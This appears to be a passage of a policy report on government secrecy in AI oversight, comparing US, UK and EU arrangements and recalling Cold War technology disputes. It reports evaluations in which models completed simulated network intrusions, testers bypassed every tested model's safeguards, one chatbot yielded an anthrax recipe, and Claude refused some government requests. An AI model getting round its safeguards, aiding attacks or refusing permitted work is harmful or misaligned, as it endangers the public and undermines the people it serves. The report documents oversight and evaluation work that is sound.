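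The public saw almost none of the evidence, and Anthropic apparently saw little more. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other companies' models shared it. Neither Anthropic nor the government had published enough detail for an outside specialist to judge which was right. There is no public evidence that the government relied on classified material. A private letter need not be classified, and the department may have chosen not to publish its reasons.

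The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the suspension lasted 18 days. No court is known to have ruled on the directive. A lawsuit would have faced an unusual obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions under it from the public-comment procedure and the ordinary rules for judicial review. Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

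Just Security suggested that the department could have ended speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how to remove it. It added that an administration unwilling to regulate AI safety more generally might only be able to issue private orders to individual companies. If so, a policy of avoiding regulation can lead to more secrecy, because officials who become alarmed about a model have no published rule to apply.

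### The supply-chain designation

The other dispute left a much fuller record. The Defense Department wanted the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, both of which Congress wrote mainly to address sabotage and similar threats. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both California and Washington.

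In California, the government's whole explanation came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, later a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's staff replied in sworn statements that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has been delivered for use on the department's systems. The department and its contractors also test each new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped defending this part of the memorandum.

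Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in March, but officials did not consult the people who knew how the product worked. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the determination on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The Defense Department had already granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, so the lack of a clearance was not the problem. The California record does not show that the government relied on classified evidence. The government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket and gave the court no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from warning the company.

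The open record clearly helped Anthropic. If the memorandum had been classified, a judge might have read it without showing it to Anthropic. The memorandum's claim about control of a model during an operation sounds plausible to someone who has never deployed a model, and Anthropic's engineers could not have answered it in that case.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will secretly subvert a system, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The court also found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It pointed out that the administration was also talking to Anthropic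 about using Mythos in sensitive work at the time, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result and upheld the designation by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In that earlier decision, the judges weighed what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

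Much of the difference comes from the wording of the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, will interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could limit military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The government no longer had to show that the company meant harm. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

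But the majority was also more deferential. It asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events, such as Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The California court noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had quickly worked to fix the problem. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate in an operation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes.

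The courts also disagreed about motive. The California court found that the designation was retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted it. The appeals court acknowledged that the department had not followed the required procedure before the designation, but considered the error harmless. Judging by the law firms' summaries, this is the weaker part of its reasoning, because the procedure would have given Anthropic a chance to correct the memorandum's technical mistake before the decision. The majority seems to have thought that the correction would not have changed the result.

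Mondaq describes the two cases as resting on the same facts and record. The law firms' summaries mention no classified evidence before the appeals court, though they do not rule out a sealed filing. Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to explain why the government won in Washington. Courts can defer heavily to officials even when the evidence is public, and they would probably defer at least as much if the evidence were a secret test score.

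The California court permanently blocked the designation under the first statute, but the one under the second remained in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

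## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work?

In the United States, an intelligence agency sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. Britain assigns testing to a civilian institute, which publishes some results but cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Union has a regulator that can demand access to a model and fine its developer, but no intelligence agency like the NSA to advise that regulator.

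### UK AISI and the intelligence agencies

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In Kyle (2025), *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary told a committee chair that the new name was meant to reflect the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet.

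The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, more than half of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its job advertisement from June. Two people lead the institute as equals. The chief research officer runs the science, while the director handles policy, operations and work with the national security community. Some of the staff came from the intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The institute also helps those agencies prepare for new threats, the report says, but what they tell each other is not public.

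The closest British equivalent of the NSA is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations on protecting themselves. When UK AISI published alarming results about two OpenAI models on 1 December 2026, the NCSC issued advice on how to respond. It warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and urged organisations to disconnect anything that did not need the internet, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that in October the government also asked UK AISI and the NCSC to work with the culture department on ways to contain AI agents that misbehave.

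Britain has no publicly known counterpart to the covered frontier model, and there is no legal effect when a model crosses a threshold in one of UK AISI's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute also can't compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements.

### Vetting at UK AISI

British vetting has several levels. The lowest is a baseline check of identity, right to work and criminal record. Above it are the Counter Terrorist Check, which does not by itself give access to classified files; Security Check (SC), for regular access to Secret material; and Developed Vetting (DV), for unsupervised access to Top Secret material.

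Clearance requirements at UK AISI vary by role, and some roles need no national security vetting, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for the cyber team, lists the baseline check as required and the ability to pass the Counter Terrorist Check as preferred, and mentions higher levels only as exceptions. The director needs SC. A scientist studying chemical and biological risks must obtain and keep DV, according to the institute's *Research Scientist* advertisement, and that post is closed to some nationalities.

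The institute can, however, hire people of almost any nationality for most technical jobs and sponsor their visas. An American, Xander Davies, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. Under the American citizenship rule, a foreign expert of similar ability would have little chance of working on the NSA's benchmark.

More open recruitment brings in people who may not qualify for Developed Vetting, which usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain. A researcher who moved to London to join the institute in 2023 could not normally obtain it before 2033. Some of the people who understand the models best may therefore be unable to read intelligence about who is misusing them.

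### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it. Six days later, the institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

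A real intrusion involves many such steps in sequence, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI and CAISI later gave Kimi K3 the same test. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit.

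The model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

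A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Because the institute published the counts, anyone can check how strong this evidence of progress is. If the two versions' nine successes on The Last Ones had fallen at random among their 20 attempts, one version would have beaten the other by three or more about 37 per cent of the time. That improvement could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had solved that simulation before.

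The April report nevertheless leaves out a lot. Of the five parts of an assessment (tasks, threshold, raw results, conclusion and policy advice), it gives the conclusion in full and outlines the tasks, referring readers to a separate paper for more on the simulated network. It summarises the results without the logs of the model's commands, and it sets no threshold. Its policy advice is basic (install updates, control access and keep records). The report does not cover biology, chemistry or how well the model's safeguards would resist a determined user. It also doesn't mention classified findings, so readers can't tell whether there are any.

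Ministers used the results within days. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, they wrote that the institute now thought the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months rather than every eight. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities to 4.7 months in February, and it was unsure whether the latest models marked a new trend or a single jump. The letter didn't mention that uncertainty, but business leaders could read about it in the institute's publications.

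### What else UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI used to publish few reports on named models. By January 2026 it had published detailed evaluations of only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had tested 22 others without naming them and found ways around the safeguards of every one. It also summarises its work across models in the Frontier AI Trends Report, which makes no policy recommendations. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

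The government is also selective about what it confirms. In January a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, however, he volunteered that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The New York Times watched the testers get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot and agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. Commercial considerations may also matter, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to supply its next model.

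The December results show the same mixture. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, and TRT Haber put the cost at $50 in tokens. The institute added that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This probably refers to the limits of the test, since the institute's remark followed a warning that the results were a minimum, but it could also refer to secret results. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did, and OpenAI had already been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks.

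The British Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI, because the institute is part of a government department, but it does not cover GCHQ. The department may refuse to release anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ without weighing the public interest, but it must weigh the public interest before withholding information to protect a company's commercial interests. As in the United States, involving an intelligence agency therefore makes even harmless information harder to obtain.

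### What Parliament can see

One parliamentary committee, the Intelligence and Security Committee, routinely sees classified material. It has nine members from both houses and oversees the three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, under a 2013 Act. The prime minister nominates its members and can have sensitive passages removed from its reports. Ministers can also withhold particular information from the committee.

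The committee could ask GCHQ what it knows about a model, but the committee's authority over UK AISI is less clear. The original list of bodies the committee oversees dates from 2013, ten years before the institute was created. That list covers the Cabinet Office's intelligence and national security staff but not the whole department, so the institute's move to the Cabinet Office did not automatically put it under the committee's oversight.

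The committees that cover AI as a business or science issue have no right to classified papers, though ministers may brief them in private. They work mostly through public letters. In September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent Narayan questions about the Hugging Face attack and announced in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that she would publish his reply. The NCSC wrote to the Treasury Committee about frontier models in July, and the committee published the letter in September.

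Even an unclassified meeting can be hard to arrange. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

The prime minister has better access. In late November the institute's two directors sent him a letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which he quoted to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. MPs and outside specialists can dispute this advice because the directors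 published it instead of giving it in private.

### The EU's AI Office and scientific panel

The European Union has more formal power over developers than Britain does. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

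The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a crude measure of danger, because a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. But the threshold is public, so anyone can read it and argue that it is wrong.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, sells its model Finch in Europe. If Finch's training exceeded the threshold, Larkspur must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company must also test Finch, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand Larkspur's test results. If those are not enough, it can evaluate Finch itself and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can then require Larkspur to reduce the risk and, as a last resort, to withdraw Finch from the European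 market. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives American officials none of these powers.

The Act gives outside experts a part in this procedure through a scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. Members must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission does not have to act on the alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model. The Act's membership criteria do not include a security clearance, so a professor on the panel could examine a model that an equally qualified American professor could not.

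Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who helps to apply it to protect confidential information. The article mentions national security and classified documents, but it begins with intellectual property and trade secrets. The AI Office gets most of its information from developers, so commercial confidentiality is the main reason for secrecy in the EU system. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the same protection for trade secrets, but it has no general duty to publish its evaluations of them.

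Under the EU's rules on public access, the Commission must release a commercially sensitive document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but this override does not apply to the exception for public security.

### The exclusion of national security

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. The Act covers a model on general sale even if an army also buys it. But if a country's intelligence agency tests whether the model could help foreign spies, the test is that country's responsibility.

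The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Suppose French intelligence officers discovered that criminals were using Finch to attack hospitals. They could warn the AI Office, but the Act would not oblige them to reveal their evidence. The AI Office might conclude from Larkspur's documents that the risk was modest, while the French officers knew it was greater.

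France also has its own evaluation institute, INESIA, which the government's defence and national security secretariat helps to run. This means sensitive French findings can stay in a national body that has closer links to the security services than the AI Office does.

The EU's AI Office can force a company to provide access to a model, but it can't force a member state to share its intelligence. The United States has almost the reverse problem, because the NSA has intelligence about attackers but can't force a company to submit a model.

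### Sharing results between allied institutes

A government that receives another country's classified information normally may not pass it on without that country's consent. If the NSA gave Britain its score for Finch, UK AISI could not forward it to the AI Office without American consent. Within the institute, only staff with the right clearance and a need to know could see the score, and the NSA might limit access to certain nationalities. Such a limit would make the score harder for UK AISI to use, because the institute can hire people from almost anywhere.

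The best-developed arrangement for sharing classified information between governments is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a signals intelligence agreement that the United States and Britain signed in 1946, so the NSA and GCHQ have been exchanging secrets for decades. The EU has had agreements on protecting classified information with the United States since 2007 and with Britain since 2021. Japan also has agreements with both countries. All of these arrangements allow sharing, but none requires an agency to hand over a particular test result.

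The testing institutes' own international network is wider and includes Kenya and Singapore. Its first joint exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, an openly available model, which raised no problems with classified information. UK AISI and CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 also concerned an open-weight model.

Britain temporarily lost early access to some American models in September 2026, and classification was not the main obstacle. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month without letting UK AISI test it first. De Zoete told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this, according to Business Standard's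 *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review frontier models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Narayan was confident that it would continue, but he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A treaty on classified information would not have helped, because the companies held the models and the American government could ask them not to share.

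### The three systems compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA and its partners, on a classified benchmark; CAISI, under agreements with developers | UK AISI, under voluntary agreements | Developers, by law; the AI Office or experts it appoints, when it chooses |
| Who decides | The director of the NSA on the threshold; the developer on release | Ministers on policy; the developer on release | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
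| What is published | The order, but not the threshold; few official results | Scores and methods for some named models; trends across unnamed ones | The law, its threshold and a list of models with systemic risk; no general duty to publish evaluations |
| Which outsiders take part | Cleared experts whom an agency needs; companies that officials consult | Specialists of almost any nationality, as employees; research partners | The scientific panel and contractors |
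| Main reason for secrecy | Classification | Security and developers' confidentiality | Developers' confidentiality |

American secrecy has critics both in Congress and abroad. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), US senators warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. Britain's publications do not remove that risk, because UK AISI can't guarantee access to the American models.

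Money explains part of the difference between Britain and the United States. UK AISI has far more funding than CAISI, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* says the autumn budget promised it another £120 million. A larger staff can write more reports. But comparing UK AISI only with CAISI would be a mistake, because the NSA is a very large agency and its spending on the benchmark is not public.

Their legal roles differ too. UK AISI can publish a score without deciding whether a model needs special handling. If Britain adopted a legal threshold, companies might try to train models that scored just below it, and the institute would have a stronger reason to keep its tasks secret. The EU's enforcement powers are only four months old, so its law shows what the Commission is allowed to do more clearly than how it will use those powers.

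A government can publish useful cyber results about a named American model without publishing the attacks. OpenAI submitted Astra for the classified American review, and UK AISI later published results for the same model. The NSA could probably release something similar, unless its score would reveal the threshold or the tasks used in the test. No attack is publicly known to have started from a British report, though attackers rarely disclose their sources.

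## What happened when earlier technology policy rested on secret evidence?

The classified tests of frontier models are too new for anyone to know how secrecy will affect the decisions based on them. But the American government has relied on secret technical evidence before, and the records of three older disputes are now largely open. The disputes were over encryption in the 1990s, a missile shield in the late 1960s, and two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. In each, some outside scientists saw the restricted material, while others had to argue without it.

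### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by promising to buy many of the devices.

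The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA, but also gave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold one part of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent an access packet containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could record the call, obtain both parts of the chip's key from the agencies, unlock the packet and decrypt the conversation without having to break Skipjack.

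The NSA had classified the Skipjack cipher as Secret, which made cryptographers suspicious because they normally come to trust a cipher by publishing it and letting others try to break it. President Bill Clinton therefore directed officials to let respected outside experts examine Skipjack and report publicly on its strength. NIST invited 11 experts on condition that they obtain security clearances, and six declined.

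The five who accepted first met at the end of June 1993 and reported on 28 July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) write in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* that Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher to them. Dorothy Denning then ran tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from the agency's programmers, and Stephen Kent compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew. The panel also asked Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not a member, to suggest tests.

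One way to break a cipher is to try every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 binary digits, 24 more than those of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual commercial cipher of the time, so there were 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to cost what a search of DES's keys cost in 1993. Anyone who knows the key lengths can repeat this calculation.

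The panel needed access to answer the harder question of whether Skipjack's structure allowed a shortcut. A full study would have taken many years, so its five members mainly reviewed the NSA's evaluation and added a few tests. They found no significant risk of a shortcut and concluded that Skipjack would remain just as strong if the NSA published it. The secrecy served to hide the agency's design techniques and to stop people from building compatible devices that lacked the access packet.

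The outside panel was not fully independent. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, and David Maher worked for AT&T, which was selling the device. But the panel's main conclusion has held up. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers soon found a shortcut against a version with 31 of its 32 steps, but no shortcut against the full cipher is publicly known.

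The flaw that embarrassed the government was in the access packet. NSA staff had briefed the five reviewers on the packet, but the panel had left it for a later report. Blaze found the flaw without seeing the classified design. The NSA had lent him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. He sent data to the card, observed what it accepted, and discovered that the chip's check on the packet was too weak. With some trial and error, a user could produce a false packet that another chip would accept but the police could not use, and so get Skipjack's protection without giving the government a way in.

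The New York Times put the discovery on its front page. NIST replied on 2 June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's own estimate that the method would take 28 minutes, too long for the start of a telephone call, and argued that criminals would find it easier to use a different device. These points were reasonable, but NIST also disclosed that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature. NIST had issued the federal standard for the scheme, Smid's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), only four months earlier. Officials may already have known of the weakness, but most of the public first learned of it from Blaze.

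Secrecy may have helped the standard get approved, but it probably wasn't why the Clipper chip failed. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a stronger packet. The government would have had to protect a growing store of keys that spies would want, and the special hardware made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. People could raise both objections in 1993 without secret information.

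### The 1996 report on encryption policy

The five reviewers had examined a cipher, but in November 1993 Congress requested a study of the whole encryption policy, including the export controls that kept American companies from selling strong encryption abroad. The National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the national academies of science and engineering, formed a committee of 16. Its members included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general and Hellman, and some were openly suspicious of the government. The law requesting the study directed the NSA to cooperate fully.

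The National Research Council's committee on encryption policy had 16 members, 13 of whom held full clearances and received classified briefings. Those 13 concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The secret details mattered to officials deciding what to do in a particular case. For instance, the committee learned what certain countries' intelligence services were doing. An official who deals with one of those countries needs to know its name, but a citizen deciding whether to support export controls needs to know only that some countries are friendly and others are not. The report had no classified annex, and the committee withheld no finding on grounds of secrecy.

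Thirteen committee members with varied views learned the secret facts, and the committee still recommended a considerable change of policy. It called for no legal limits on encryption within the United States, a gradual relaxation of export controls, and decisions based on open public discussion. This was about as direct a test as possible of a claim that defenders of secret policies often make, that their critics would agree with them if they knew the same facts.

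The members admitted that they could not tell whether an agency had withheld evidence. They gave two main reasons for thinking that no agency had. First, several members had long experience of the agencies' classified work and heard nothing that conflicted with that experience. Second, the agencies had every motive to make the best case for their own positions. The second reason is convincing for evidence that would have supported the agencies, but much less so for evidence of their mistakes.

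The committee also heard from people without clearances. It took testimony at open sessions, including one at a conference on computers and privacy, and reviewed nearly a hundred emails from the public. Clearing the members took up about five of the 18 months between the committee's first meeting and its report. The National Research Council also warned that policy was moving too slowly for the market. The export rules had not changed significantly since 1992, while companies updated their products every several months to a year.

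By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the rules and dropped the idea of holding copies of keys. The committee's report was only one influence, since software companies wanted foreign customers and strong encryption was already available on foreign websites. Still, the cleared members' conclusion makes it unlikely that secret evidence decisively justified the older policy.

### Secret advisers and the missile shield

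In September 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, an anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system. It would use nuclear-armed interceptors to defend against a small Chinese attack, although China did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States.

Many of the scientists who opposed Sentinel had previously advised the government in secret. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower brought a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Many of its members had worked on radar or nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Primack and von Hippel (1974) write in *Advice and Dissent* that Eisenhower, after consulting the committee, decided against an early missile shield because the technology was inadequate. John Kennedy's science advisers later persuaded him to do the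 same.

JASON, founded in December 1959, was a separate group of mostly academic physicists with clearances who studied technical problems for the Defense Department. About a third of its first members later won Nobel prizes, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). The two groups overlapped, and JASON's first chairman, Marvin Goldberger, also led the White House committee's panel on strategic weapons.

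Early in 1967 McNamara invited every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research to meet President Lyndon Johnson. All but the current director of research, John Foster, advised against deploying a missile defence system. Johnson went ahead under pressure from Congress, the military and Richard Nixon, who was threatening to make missile defence an election issue. When McNamara announced Sentinel, he cited these advisers as opponents of a large system against the Soviet Union, but did not mention that nearly all of them also opposed the small one he was announcing.

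Official scientific opinion was not unanimous, however. In its *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, confined itself mainly to technical questions but added that there seemed to be a need for a missile shield.

### Arguing from public physics

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped develop the atomic bomb, had long opposed missile defence in his secret advice. In 1967 he began to argue against it in public, and he got the Defense Department's permission to use some previously classified material. He and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, set out the case in Scientific American in March 1968.

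One of Bethe's main arguments was that decoys could overwhelm Spartan, Sentinel's long-range interceptor, which was meant to destroy warheads in space. Because space has no air to slow it, a metallic balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead at the same speed, and radar may be unable to tell them apart. The atmosphere slows the balloon much more than the warhead, but by the time they enter it, it is too late for Spartan to intercept the warhead. If an attacker sends ten warheads, each with nine balloons, the defender sees 100 objects and needs at least 100 Spartans to be sure of firing at every warhead, and a balloon costs far less than an interceptor.

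Supporters of Sentinel argued that China's first missiles would be too simple to carry good decoys. Bethe replied that China would design its missiles with the American system in mind. However, Time's *The ABM* reported from his Senate testimony in March 1969 that he called the system's components well designed and accepted using Sprint, a short-range interceptor that worked inside the atmosphere, to protect missile bases.

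Anyone who had studied some physics at school could follow this reasoning, but could not check every assumption about radar. Scientists in several cities used it in campaigns against local Sentinel bases. *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book (1974), describes how Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, found out where the bases would go by writing to local newspapers and city officials. At least seven of the first ten were close to population centres. Mack and others thought this suspicious, because a thin shield with a range of about 400 miles did not need bases in cities.

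Edward Stern, a physicist at the University of Washington, happened to have a clearance, and one of the state's senators arranged a classified briefing for him. Afterwards he told his colleagues that he could not give details but that their arguments were right. They had to take his word, but they knew him and he had no obvious reason to mislead them.

Near Chicago, someone asked an army colonel how far from the city the missile base could be without losing effectiveness. He refused to answer "for security reasons". Physicists from the nearby Argonne National Laboratory explained to reporters that anyone could work out the answer from the Spartan missile's published range. Army officials declined to attend another meeting because information about the sites was classified. All but about 25 of the nearly 400 people at that meeting opposed the base.

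Secrecy hurt the army in these meetings because it let the scientists speak unopposed. But most residents cared less about decoys than about the small chance that a warhead would explode by accident in their suburb. On 14 March 1969, President Nixon moved the bases away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main purpose became protecting American missiles in remote silos. The change satisfied many suburban residents but few of the scientists, and the Federation of American Scientists (1969) announced within a week that it would keep opposing deployment.

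### Misquoted advisers and the Senate's vote

In the Senate, former advisers such as Bethe testified against the system, while the White House asked current advisers to keep their views confidential. Senators therefore had to learn what the current advisers thought from officials, whose accounts were sometimes misleading.

David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told senators in March 1969 that he had discussed the system with Wolfgang Panofsky, a leading physicist and government adviser. Two days later, Panofsky testified that the two men had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He considered the deployment unwise. Primack and von Hippel report that the President's Science Advisory Committee was not consulted until three days after Nixon announced his decision.

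On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Senator Margaret Chase Smith to bar spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Senators then rejected, by 51 to 49, an amendment that would have allowed research but not deployment. The two votes allowed construction of the first two bases to go ahead.

The clearest misuse of secret advice came the following year, when the administration wanted more Safeguard bases. Foster told senators that a group of scientists, including some opponents of the system, had reported that the equipment would do what the Defense Department wanted. The report was confidential, so the senators could not check his claim. But Goldberger and another member, Sidney Drell, wrote to the Senate that the group had made no such finding, and then testified against the system. The Defense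 Department released the report in July 1970. In it, the scientists said they believed that engineers could devise a more cost-effective way to protect the missile silos.

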